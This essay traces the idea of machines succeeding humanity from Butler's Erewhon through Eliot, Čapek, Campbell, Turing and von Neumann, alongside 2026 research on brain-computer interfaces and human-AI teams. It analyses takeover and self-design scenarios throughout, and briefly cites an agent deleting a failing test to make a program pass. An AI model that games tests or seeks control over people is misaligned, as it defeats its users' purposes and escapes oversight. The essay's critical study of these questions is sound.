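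He also assumes part of what he has to prove when he uses the word "infancy", which implies that machines will grow up. People know that babies grow up only because they have seen many earlier babies become adults, and nobody had seen a steam engine go through a comparable change.

### The fear of speed

In most of these replies, the professor readily concedes that present machines are not very capable. "I fear none of the existing machines," he writes. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He even wants to destroy the more advanced machines, though he admits that they are harmless in themselves.

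This is more reasonable than it sounds, because a machine that doubles its ability every ten years has only half a person's ability ten years before it matches one. Anyone who judged it by its performance at that point would see nothing to worry about. With change that fast, people who wait for a dangerous machine to appear before they act may have very little time left.

The professor supports the claim of such speed by comparing twenty million years of conscious life with a thousand years of machine progress. If the twenty million years were a single day, the thousand years would take up a little over four seconds. This comparison doesn't measure how fast machines improve. The professor observes that a great deal happened in a short time and infers that a great deal more will happen in the next twenty million years.

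Past rates of growth need not continue. A baby, for example, usually doubles its birth weight in about five months. If it kept doubling at that rate until its tenth birthday, it would weigh nearly 60,000 tonnes.

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot had already shown that the temperatures between which a heat engine operates limit how much heat it can turn into work. With steam at 180°C and a condenser at 40°C, no engine can convert more than about 31% of the heat. Engineers could raise the limit by using hotter steam, or they could turn to a different kind of machine. The professor expected something to replace steam one day. But he needed a reason to think that a better kind of machine would be available whenever one kind reached its limit, and he did not offer one.

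This means the professor could not know that progress would continue until machines overtook people, but it doesn't show that progress would slow down first. His conclusion that people should watch the movement "jealously" needs much weaker evidence than his conclusion that they should start destroying machines.

### What the analogies can show

The facts in the machine chapters are mostly sound for their time. The "distortion" that Butler admitted to Darwin comes mainly from the professor expecting his analogies to prove too much.

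An argument by analogy starts from similarities between two things and concludes that they are probably alike in some further way. Such arguments range from very strong ones to ones that give their conclusions only minimal plausibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a strong example, in which engineers use water flowing through pipes to predict the stresses in a structure. This works because equations of the same form govern both. The professor's analogies are close to the weak end of the range. Clover and steam engines both need help to multiply, but no known law covers both, so the history of clover is a poor guide to the future of engines.

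Darwin also relied on an analogy, the one between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals, but he claimed little for it. In an 1860 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that this analogy and some known facts about living things made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree". He then checked whether the hypothesis explained a large number of other facts. (Some scholars dispute this account of his reasoning.) The professor never checks his own hypothesis against other facts. He could have found out, for example, whether the human labour needed to build and run an engine of a given power had fallen over the previous fifty years, and by how much.

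Evidence can raise the probability of an outcome and still leave it unlikely. If a reader thought there was one chance in a thousand that machines would succeed humanity, and the professor's analogies made it ten times as probable, the chance would still be only one in a hundred. That might justify precautions, depending on how burdensome they were, but it would not justify Butler's claim in 1863 that the outcome was simply a question of time.

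A likeness can also support different conclusions. The clergyman William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that the bodies of animals are as intricate as machines and so, like machines, must have had a designer. Atmore points out that Butler accepted the likeness but drew the opposite conclusion. If animals are like machines and nobody designed them, then machines might come to life as animals did. The likeness alone cannot show which conclusion is right, because that depends on how animals and machines come about.

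The professor's other favourite method is to ask where one thing ends and another begins. "Who can draw the line?" he asks about consciousness. He argues that a hen's eggshell is as much a machine as an egg cup, because both are devices for holding an egg. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line*, part of an online textbook, calls it the "line-drawing fallacy" to argue that two things don't really differ because nobody can draw a definite line between them. There is no exact point at which red becomes orange, yet some things are clearly red and others clearly are not. Philosophers have discussed such cases at length because of a puzzle about heaps, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one, so apparently no amount of wheat could be a heap. Heaps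 of wheat do exist, so that reasoning must be wrong somewhere.

Even if consciousness fades gradually from people to molluscs to potatoes, a steam engine may not be anywhere on that scale. Baldness also has no sharp boundary, but that doesn't place a billiard ball on the scale between hairy and bald men. The professor's question is fair to ask of an opponent who insists that there is a sharp line machines can never cross, because that opponent ought to be able to say where it is.

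The point about gradual change also supports one part of the professor's argument. If servants become masters imperceptibly, there may be no particular day on which machines take charge, and people might conclude that they never did. That would be the same mistake as watching grains of wheat fall one at a time and denying that there was a heap.

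## Are machines our rivals or extensions of ourselves?

By the summer of 1865 Butler was studying art in London. On 29 July the *Press* printed his *Lucubratio Ebria*, a title that means roughly "tipsy night-work", and the article opens with a glass of hot whisky and water. In 1901 he recalled it as treating machines from a different point of view. In it he calls it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, in thinking of machines as "identities" that will one day triumph over mankind. He kept up the disguise by writing of journeys "from here to England", although he was already in England.

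The article puts forward the extension view, that machines are parts of people. Other animals have only the limbs they grow, and those change over millions of years through causes the animals do not control. Butler imagined a wise monkey that learned to carry a stick. Its descendants leaned on sticks until they could walk upright, then found they could also use them to beat their younger brothers, and later as levers. Man had become what Butler called a "vertebrate machinate mammal", able to add limbs outside his body by forethought. Butler counted an umbrella as one of man's organs and held that part of his memory is in his pocket-book.

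In 1863 Butler took the speed of mechanical progress to mean that machines would overtake people, but in 1865 he took it to mean that people were advancing faster than any other animal, because each invention added to them. His supporting example, that Chinese civilisation had stopped changing because the Chinese had stopped inventing, was false and a common European prejudice. If machines are limbs, the premise that they improve faster than people makes little sense, since improving a limb improves its owner. But this depends partly on what counts as a limb. A steam crane has surpassed its driver unless it counts as part of him, in which case he has grown stronger. The extension view therefore needs a rule for deciding which machines count.

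Butler later based a few pages of *Erewhon* on the article. In *The Machines*, the last of the novel's machine chapters, an unnamed author uses the extension view to answer the professor who wants to destroy the machines. This author says that when a man digs, the spade lengthens his forearm. The shaft is an extra bone and the iron plate is a new kind of hand. The author also calls a train "a seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once".

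A spade is a good example of a machine as an extension of its user because the digger's arm directs it. The train is a bad example because the railway company decides where it goes, and the five hundred passengers have only bought seats.

### Weak bodies and rich men

The Erewhonian author's one serious fear was that machines would make weak people nearly as capable as strong ones. Weak people would then survive and pass on their weakness, until the body became a useless remnant like the knob on Butler's tobacco pipe and man was "nothing but soul and mechanism". He offers no evidence that bodies were declining, and his worry about heredity was typical of the period. But the intelligent, passionless being he imagines at the end closely resembles the successors in Butler's letter of 1863. Taken far enough, the extension view can lead to much the same beings as the view it was meant to replace,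 except that they would have human ancestors.

Butler treats the other danger as a joke. *Lucubratio Ebria* divides mankind mainly into rich and poor, because a man who can attach part of a steamship to himself is a more highly organised creature than one who cannot. It calls the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". A writer in *Erewhon* classifies men by their horsepower and finds that only millionaires have the full set of limbs. Both works compare poor people's respect for the rich to a dog's feeling for man.

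In 1863 Butler wrote that people would be to machines what dogs are to people. The comparison works better if machines are extensions of their owners, because a man who could pay for a thousand horsepower really did give orders to other people. On this view, most people could lose their say in how they live because of machines, even if the machines ruled nobody. Human primacy would survive, since some humans would still decide what happens.

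### Bernal's mechanical man

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal proposed building machinery into living tissue, which he thought would be the decisive step in extending the human body. He started, much as Butler had, with an ape picking up a stone. Clothes and spectacles had since become part of the "effective human body", but they had stayed outside its cells.

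Bernal considered limbs wasteful because they used nine-tenths of the food energy of a civilised worker, who relied more and more on his mind. In what he called a fable, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. An artificial heart and lungs keep his brain alive, and its nerves connect to whatever instruments he needs. In time this becomes the normal second stage of life. People spend 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then move into short cylinders where their brains may last for 300 or even 1,000 years.

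Bernal himself raised the obvious objection that people could get all the control they wanted from responsive machines without altering their bodies. He replied that human physiology must become the limit sooner or later. But the brain is the one part his cylinder leaves unchanged, and better limbs will not help if the brain is the limit. He needed his later stages to overcome that limit. In them, brains would join into compound minds and synthetic parts would gradually replace living cells. He thought replacing a brain cell would not interrupt consciousness. By the end, the heritage of the original life on Earth would effectively disappear.

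Bernal may have been right about each cell, but small steps can add up to a large change, as with the heap of wheat, and he gives little reason to think that the being at the end would still be human. This did not trouble him much. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," he wrote, while mechanical man was "more in the true tradition of a further evolution". He did admit that people would probably alter their bodies first and learn the effects on their minds afterwards, which might "wreck the whole organism".

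Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening, but he doubted that everyone would take part. He thought perhaps a tenth of the world's people, scientists and those who thought like them, would change, and the rest would be too comfortable to object until it was too late. The altered people might reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence, or they might leave for space and keep the Earth as "a human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were in one. Science's need to recruit talent from the whole population and scientists' feeling that they belonged to humanity stood in the way of such a split, but Bernal expected both to weaken with time.

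The people in the zoo would have lost control of their future, and it would hardly matter to them that their keepers had human ancestors. So extending humans with machines would, at best, save only the people who were extended.

### Merging in 2026

The best-known modern version of the idea is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicts that people will merge with their machines and that human ability will be transformed by 2045. Inc. Russia recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merge might come between 2025 and 2075, and that he saw it as the best case for humanity. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Elon Musk also expects humans and machines to become one. The idea is attractive because, if people become part of the machines, the beings that succeed humanity will be people's own later selves.

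The devices are much more modest. Musk's company Neuralink implants electrodes in the brains of paralysed people so that they can operate a computer. In November 2026 US regulators allowed it to start a pivotal trial, whose results could support a later request for approval. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work by then and that the implant was still experimental. According to the company's own figures, given in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several users have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse, and some have typed up to 40 words a minute. These speeds matter a great deal to someone who cannot move, but most other people can already reach them with a mouse.

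Other companies hope to avoid surgery. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million in January 2026, with OpenAI as its largest backer, according to MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026). Oreskovic's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reports that Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, whose planned system involves snorting nanoparticles. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), Naomi Bashkansky predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to AIs mainly by thought, through a headband, and that AIs will become "a natural, joyful extension of you".

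In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) warns that many people are getting used to the push to digitise the whole world, including humanity. The Erewhonian professor had a similar fear.

### A test for limbs

Whether an AI could be an extension in Butler's sense depends on what counts as a limb. One reasonable test is that a limb acts only when its owner moves it and has no aims its owner lacks.

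A spade passes both parts. An autopilot fails the first because, once switched on, it can work the controls for hours without the pilot. It passes the second because the pilot chose the course and height it holds. It may do something he does not want, such as flying into a storm, but only because the course he set leads there.

An AI agent that works alone for a day fails the first part much more thoroughly. Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when an agent has been working on a piece of research for over a day. Its user goes to make coffee and thinks briefly about a lunch appointment, and the agent, unasked, starts updating a chart for the occasion. An employer would welcome this initiative from an assistant, but an arm that acted without direction would alarm its owner.

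The second part is harder to judge. The agent's goal comes from its user, but the agent chooses the steps, and a step can satisfy the words of an instruction while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might delete the test that fails. The company that trained the agent also shapes what it does, much as the railway company in Erewhon takes passengers where they want to go only if it also chooses to run trains there.

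Something can fail this test without being a rival, as employees and sheepdogs do. Butler's two articles described machines as either our limbs or our successors, but a person and an AI agent are more like partners, and a partnership may not last once one partner is no longer useful.

### Does the human partner help?

Merging with machines would protect human primacy if the merged being needed its human part. If the machine did just as well alone, the competition between owners that the professor described would favour leaving the person out. Researchers can't yet test merged people, but many have tested people who work with an AI.

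*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined the results of 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read them. People with generative AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Results varied widely between studies, and pairs did better when the person and the AI divided the work.

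How well a person and an AI perform together seems to depend a great deal on which is stronger alone. In 2024 the same team analysed 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

Part of the reason is that a pair beats the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's mistakes than they wrongly overrule its right answers. An AI that gets 60 cases right out of 100 leaves 40 mistakes to correct, while one that gets 95 right leaves five. A person who corrected all five would still make the pair worse than the AI alone by overruling six right answers. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive formal conditions for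 a pair to beat both its members. In seven clinical case studies, they also found a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage made people less likely to correct it.

People can also fail by trusting the AI too little. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three in 37.2% of cases, while those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. In 93 of the 178 instances where a clinician began with a wrong answer and then saw a correct suggestion, the clinician stayed wrong. The written cases were tidier than those of real patients, which may have inflated the AI's score.

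Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, to questions that ranged from science to spotting lies. A program, rather than a person, then decided whose answer to keep, based on each side's confidence. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a program that always chose correctly would have reached only about 78%.

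In some jobs, people still improve the results. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people managing stock with an AI's help did about 10% better than either people or the AI alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant generally outperformed both the assistant and unassisted reviewers. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) found that when teams checked whether published social science could be reproduced, human teams with AI help beat AI-led teams but did no better than people working without AI. Practice might help too. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the poor average results for human–AI teams reflect too little attention to how people learn.

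These findings weaken the case for merging with machines as a way to stay in charge. However, they mostly measure how well people perform a task, and control also depends on who chooses the task. A shipowner who cannot navigate still decides where the ship goes. People could likewise set the goals and leave the rest to AI, but they would not need an implant to do that.

A faster connection would not have solved the problem in the kidney trial either. The clinicians could read GPT-5's suggestions, but they did not act on about half of the ones that would have corrected their mistakes. An implant could change that by making people more willing to accept the AI's advice. But the more it did so, the closer their answers would be to those of the AI alone, and the less those answers would depend on their own judgement.

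## What did writers add before the first computers?

Butler never explained how machines would manage without engineers, or why they would want to rule anyone. From about 1867 to 1935, other writers proposed answers, mostly in fiction. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of a later book by Taylor and Dorin, describes much of this fiction, and the chapter before it covers the Victorians.

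### A machine that learns

In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of modern economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a Cambridge University discussion society. He was then a young mathematician interested in philosophy, and he wanted to know how much of the mind a purely mechanical account could explain, so he imagined a device with senses and limbs and asked what it could learn. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the main passages.

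The device contains many wheels. Whenever two of them turn together, the device joins them with a loose band. The next time one turns, the band turns the other too, but slips if something resists. Each repetition tightens the band. Suppose one wheel turns when the device detects a flame, and another when it pulls its arm away from something hot. After a few burns, detecting a flame would also turn the second wheel, and the arm would draw back before it touched the fire.

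Association alone could teach the machine bad habits, because a band tightens whether the result is good or bad. Marshall also let the machine learn from the good and bad results of its actions. He then added a second level of machinery, called the Cerebrum, so that the machine could run through a series of events internally before acting. He thought such a machine could learn language, arithmetic and mechanics, and that a very powerful one might discover laws unknown to people and "dig for its own coal in places where coal was never heard of".

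The Erewhonian professor's answer about emergencies relied on devices built for troubles an engineer had foreseen. Marshall's machine improves on this because it could learn from a trouble nobody had foreseen, if it survived the first encounter, and its Cerebrum might let it anticipate others. But his paper was a thought experiment, and he had no working machine to show that wheels and bands could do all this.

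Marshall also supposed that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best at supplying themselves with fuel would probably run longest, and natural selection would then operate without a human breeder. A machine that hoarded coal would do badly under the artificial selection in Butler's letter, because nobody would buy it, but it might do very well under natural selection. Marshall was not alarmed by this, and thought natural selection might also give machines sympathy and a moral character. He did not explain how a machine could build another. The paper was not published until 1994, so it probably had no influence on the fiction that followed.

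### Out of work and in decline

The novelist George Eliot gave her version of the argument in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Its narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and sorts the good from the bad, and wonders whether such machines will eventually supersede people. A friend named Trost replies with the extension view, that machines are only more powerful limbs and depend on us: "When we cease, they cease."

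The narrator points out that Trost himself expects better machines to need less tending. If that need keeps shrinking, machines may one day feed, repair and reproduce themselves. This is a better argument than the professor's point about the growing number of stokers and miners.

Eliot mainly adds an account of what happens to people while the machines develop. Machines take over the simpler work, and most people, with less to do, decline in body and in numbers. The cleverest hold out longer but wear out their nerves trying to follow the machines' results. By the time machines can reproduce, hardly anyone is left who could compete with them. Machines could therefore replace people without becoming as capable as Butler imagined, if people became less capable at the same time.

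Trost replies that people freed from drudgery will move on to better work, and that machines will open up enough new questions to occupy them for generations. He may be right that there would be plenty to do, but people will be paid to do it only if a machine cannot do it more cheaply, and the narrator already expects a machine that draws conclusions to develop into one that finds true premises. The predicted physical decline is much less convincing, since many of the Victorian gentry did no paid work and were in excellent health.

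Eliot also reversed the professor's argument about consciousness. Her narrator thinks machines will win without being conscious, because consciousness is "an idle parasite" that contributes nothing to the work. The narrator imagines an Earth full of elaborate activity with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". If consciousness does nothing, a machine loses nothing by lacking it. But to show that consciousness is a handicap, the narrator would need to show that it does some harm, and the narrator's only evidence is that conscious creatures make a great deal of fuss. When Trost objects to the premises, the narrator cheerfully says that nobody really holds them.

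Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*, and Trost's talk of limbs does sound like the Erewhonian author who answered the professor. *Babbage Meets Darwin* argues that Eliot could have reached these ideas independently, because she knew Darwin and because her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing about whether animals are machines. It also allows that she may have alluded to *Erewhon* on purpose. Her title refers to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871), and many readers had thought *Erewhon*, published anonymously, was its sequel.

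### Collapse without a successor

E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, but in *The Machine Stops* (1909) nothing takes humanity's place. The Machine that keeps people alive underground has a "mending apparatus", which repairs everything else. Eventually the apparatus itself needs repair, and nothing can repair it. Eliot's narrator had treated self-repair as a step towards independence for machines, but Forster saw that relying on it can also allow a single fault to destroy a whole civilisation.

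People could step in if they knew how, but by then nobody understands the Machine as a whole. They have also become used to poor substitutes. When Vashti, one of the main characters, talks to her son through the Machine, she cannot be sure whether he looks sad, because it does not transmit fine shades of expression. The picture is "good enough", and people long ago stopped asking for more. When the Machine's first faults spoil their music, they soon get used to that too. The professor had expected people to lose control by steps too small to offend them, and Forster showed how those steps might feel.

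Forster's people lose the ability to look after themselves, but the Machine acquires no purpose of its own. A few people still live on the surface without the Machine, so humanity may recover.

### Revolt and the formula

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. SF Encyclopedia's *Robots* takes the word as a sign that the play is about slavery, class and revolution. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of organic material. The factory that sells them as cheap workers also uses robots for most of its own work.

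Čapek gave his robots a motive to revolt, which Butler's machine successors lacked. A scientist at the factory experiments with making the robots more human, with feelings such as pain and irritability, and they come to despise people and revolt. Human births have meanwhile collapsed, and the robots besiege the last people on Earth in the factory. But the motive comes from one man's experiment, and the play gives little reason to think that robots without such feelings would have rebelled.

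The besieged people believe they have one thing left to bargain with, the secret formula for the robots' living material. Without it, the robots will die out when the existing ones fail, even if they win the war. Taylor and Dorin found that Čapek was the only writer they surveyed who gave serious attention to human control over robots' reproduction.

Even so, the defenders would have had a weak bargaining position. The robots could kill them that night but would not die out themselves for years. The defenders could also trade the formula only once, since the robots would need nothing more from them after reading it. They cannot trade it at all, because Helena, the manager's wife, has burned it in the hope of ending production. The robots kill everyone except one man, who cannot reconstruct the formula.

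The formula would have been far more useful before the revolt, when its owners could have stopped making robots. They kept making them because governments and manufacturers wanted more. Even permanent control of the formula might not have been enough, because at the end of the play two robots have fallen in love, and Čapek hints that they will found a new race without it.

### Machines that design their successors

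In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata", which the magazine *Weird Tales* printed in 1929, machines stop needing people to service them and begin to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Wright's narrator thinks that only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery could have prevented this. Butler had called for such a war, but he had left the improvement of machines to human engineers, who can work only so fast. Wright removed that limit by having machines design other machines, decades before anyone turned the idea into a theory.

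He was not quite the first to use it in a story. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, points to Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which an artificial brain disappears from its inventor's laboratory and builds an army of giants. The brain gives them some intelligence but deliberately not enough power to revolt, because it saw its inventor make that mistake. A machine that wanted to keep its position would have the same reason as a person to avoid creating its superior, which could slow or stop the process Wright described.

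The machines in Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) are less cautious. They need a defence against invaders, so they spend a day building F-1, a new kind of brain that contains all of science. F-1 takes up a human scientist's idea about hydrogen and builds a smaller and better machine, F-2, but burns out its own generators. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing, because "my type is better", and dissolves it. F-2 then makes a third machine to coordinate the others. The scientist's idea starts the process, but the machines need no further help with the designs.

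The narrator of Campbell's story is an obsolete machine, the last of a type that used to rule. Succession therefore continues after machines have replaced people, and every new type is liable to be replaced in turn. Succession had also begun before the invaders came. The human population had fallen from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million by 2500, halving about every 33 years. Most of the people left were "quite useless", although the machines looked after them willingly.

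The last two humans console themselves that "the children of men still live". The description partly fits, because the machines inherit human science and try to defend the people who made them. F-2's treatment of F-1 is a less encouraging example of how a successor treats its predecessor. The story does not settle the moral question of whether people ought to find the thought consoling.

Campbell's later story "The Machine" (1935) has a different ending, as *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts. A human-like people on another planet build a thinking machine and set it to work on better versions of itself. The resulting machine meets all their needs. They lose their intelligence and their ability to look after themselves, and they begin to worship it. They recover their primacy only because the machine decides that it is harming them and leaves the planet so that they can learn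 to live independently.

### What stories can show about likelihood

Marshall's paper gives the strongest support to the premise that machine ability has no limit, because it describes how a machine might learn things its maker does not know. "Automata" and *The Last Evolution* strengthen the premise about speed, and *R.U.R.* strengthens the premise about incentive. Eliot and Forster support the premise that there is no way back, since people who have lost their skills cannot easily take over again. Campbell's 1935 story also supports that premise, up to the point where the machine leaves.

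None of these works does much to support the premise that control follows ability, which was already the weakest part of Butler's case. Čapek's robots win because they are numerous and angry, but they still cannot work out the formula they need. The machines in *The Last Evolution* are far more capable than people yet continue to serve them, while the one in "The Machine" has control and gives it up.

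A story can show that an outcome is possible, as far as anyone can tell, and can expose a gap in an argument. For example, anyone who says machines must always depend on people has to explain what would stop the trend Eliot's narrator describes. But a story cannot show that an outcome is likely, because its author decides what happens next. Detail can even mislead readers. If a plot needs five events, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot has only about a 33% chance, yet a reader may well find it more believable than a bare statement of how it ends.

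The fact that so many writers imagined machines taking over adds little support to the argument. Their ideas were not independent, since Forster had read Butler and Eliot may have too. Magazines also had little use for stories in which nothing went wrong between people and machines. Taylor and Dorin acknowledge that the works they reviewed may have a dystopian bias, and that most of the writers were young white men.

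They also searched mainly in English, and Taylor has since found important works they had missed. In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), published four years before *R.U.R.*, the Hungarian writer Frigyes Karinthy sends Gulliver to a planet where machines build one another in a factory. In 1833, before either Disraeli or Butler, the German-born inventor John Adolphus Etzler had proposed machines that make more machines. He based his financial calculations on a tenfold increase every year, which would turn one machine into a million in six years. Etzler hoped to abolish work and did not expect the machines to replace anybody.

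Fiction can also affect what engineers build. DeFalco argues in *Reading Robots* that stories about robots help shape the real world as well as imitate it. A frightening story might therefore help prevent the outcome it describes if enough people took it as a warning, or make that outcome more likely if some of them tried to build what they had read about.

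## What did Turing, Wiener and Good change?

The novel *Erewhon* may have affected what engineers built. Alan Turing, the mathematician whose 1936 paper on computation helped found computer science, was particularly fond of it in his late teens. His mother thought it had "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine", as Gonçalves (2023) recounts in *Irony with a Point*.

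Between 1948 and 1965, the mathematicians Turing, John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good returned to Butler's question. They argued mostly from what computing machines can do, and relied much less than Butler had on comparisons with clover, oysters and horses. This made their claims easier to test and filled some of the gaps in his case.

### A machine that imitates other machines

On 15 May 1951 Turing gave a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, a radio service for serious music, literature and ideas. He was the third of five British computing pioneers to speak in the series. Broadcasts on the service usually had an audience of about 90,000, according to Jones (2004) in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Newspapers were calling computers "electronic brains". The physicist Douglas Hartree had opened the series by warning listeners against the idea, saying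 that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking".

Turing took the other side in *Can Digital Computers Think?* His argument rests on what he called the universality of digital computers. A digital computer can replace any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. A programmer writes a program that works out what the other machine would do with the same data, and the computer prints the same answers. For example, a mechanical adding machine carries a one by turning a wheel. A computer can instead store each wheel's position as a number and change the numbers by the same rule. If a brain is also a machine of this kind, a computer with the right program will behave like a brain.

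Turing said that people could reasonably challenge several of his assumptions. To imitate a brain, a computer must be able to calculate how the brain will behave, at least in principle, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out. The computer also needs enough speed and storage. Turing thought existing computers were probably fast enough but too small. He estimated that the task would take one at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester University, where he worked, though better storage might make a smaller one sufficient. The computer would not have to be more complicated, because the complication goes into the program. But nobody knew what to put in the program. Turing compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

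Eddington's objection is less serious than it looks. If some events in the brain are random, no computer can predict exactly what a particular person will say next, but a computer with its own random source might still give the same kinds of answer about as often. The assumption that a brain is the right sort of machine matters more, and universality cannot support it, because universality is a fact only about computers.

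For anyone who accepts that assumption, Turing's argument gives much better support than Butler's comparison with molluscs to the premise that machines have no ceiling. If what a brain does is a kind of calculation, human ability cannot be the limit for computers, and a computer that did the same calculation at twice the brain's speed would do a year's thinking in six months. The argument shows only that a suitable program exists, not that anyone will find it.

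Turing thought the best approach was to teach a machine. In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he imagined one that keeps a record of everything people have told it and every move it has made at chess or bridge. When it has to choose, it looks up similar situations in an index and checks how its earlier choices turned out. A schoolmaster who knows nothing about its inner workings presses one key for pleasure and another for pain. The scheme is a lot like the machine of wheels and bands that Alfred Marshall described in about 1867. Turing could hardly have known about Marshall's machine, but he had a real computer on which to try the idea.

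Turing expected that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These are good reasons to expect fast progress, since people spend decades learning a subject and their knowledge largely dies with them. He concluded that we should "therefore" expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. This repeats Butler's weakest step, because the talk doesn't explain how machines that think better than people would come to give them orders.

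Turing was more careful in the Third Programme talk. He allowed that people might keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then we should as a species feel "greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats might also supersede us one day, though nobody worries about this because their intelligence has hardly increased in all the time we have lived with them. Thinking machines, he said, would almost certainly come within a thousand years if they came at all. Evolution had been Butler's main evidence, but Turing used it only as a comparison.

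### Turing's irony

Readers disagree about how seriously to take these remarks. The philosopher Jack Copeland called the passages about machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, another philosopher, took them as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with a "serious edge". Gonçalves argues that they satirize intellectuals who might sacrifice independent thought to keep their power.

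Turing had been making similar remarks since 1947. In a 1948 report he wrote that people do not like to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and that intellectuals "have more to lose" than others. In 1949 a leading brain surgeon said that machines would never write a sonnet out of real feeling. Turing told *The Times* that the comparison was a little unfair, because a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". Gonçalves thinks Turing hoped that machines, each taught by an individual owner, would turn intellectual work into routine work and so spread power more widely.

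In the second talk, Turing's target is clearly the intellectuals, who he predicts will put up great opposition because they fear for their jobs. The hope is harder to find there. If machines take control, ordinary people gain no power, and the only change in their favor is that professors are humbled too. Turing may have exaggerated for effect in his last sentence, but the universality argument does not depend on that.

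### A machine that copies itself

The Erewhonian professor had argued that machines reproduce as a society, with people helping them as bees help flowers. Von Neumann, who had worked on the design of some of the first American computers, asked whether a single machine could build a complete copy of itself. He lectured on the problem from 1948 and died in 1957 before finishing his book on it, which was published in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

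It seems that no machine could build a copy of itself, because the machine would need a plan of itself. If the plan is part of the machine, the plan has to include a plan of the plan, which has to include another, and so on forever.

Von Neumann solved this problem by using the plan twice, first as instructions to follow and then as something to copy. His machine has a constructor, which reads any plan and builds what it describes from a stock of parts. It also has a copier, which duplicates any plan without acting on it, and a controller, which runs the other two in turn. Suppose an engineer gives the machine a plan that describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not the plan itself. The constructor follows the plan and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the plan, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The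 new machine is now complete and can repeat the process. The plan never has to describe itself, because the copier simply duplicates it mark by mark.

Living cells do much the same thing. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and before it divides, it copies the DNA regardless of what the DNA encodes. Von Neumann had worked out his scheme before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953.

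The scheme also explains how machines could inherit traits, which the professor had largely ignored. Von Neumann's machine carries its own plan, whereas Butler's engines depended on engineers to keep their drawings. A dent in the constructor disappears with that machine, but an error in the plan passes to all its descendants, and natural selection can preserve the error if it is useful. A plan can also describe a device that the parent lacks, so a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Čapek's besieged humans could not have bargained with such a machine by offering their secret formula, because it would already have its own plan.

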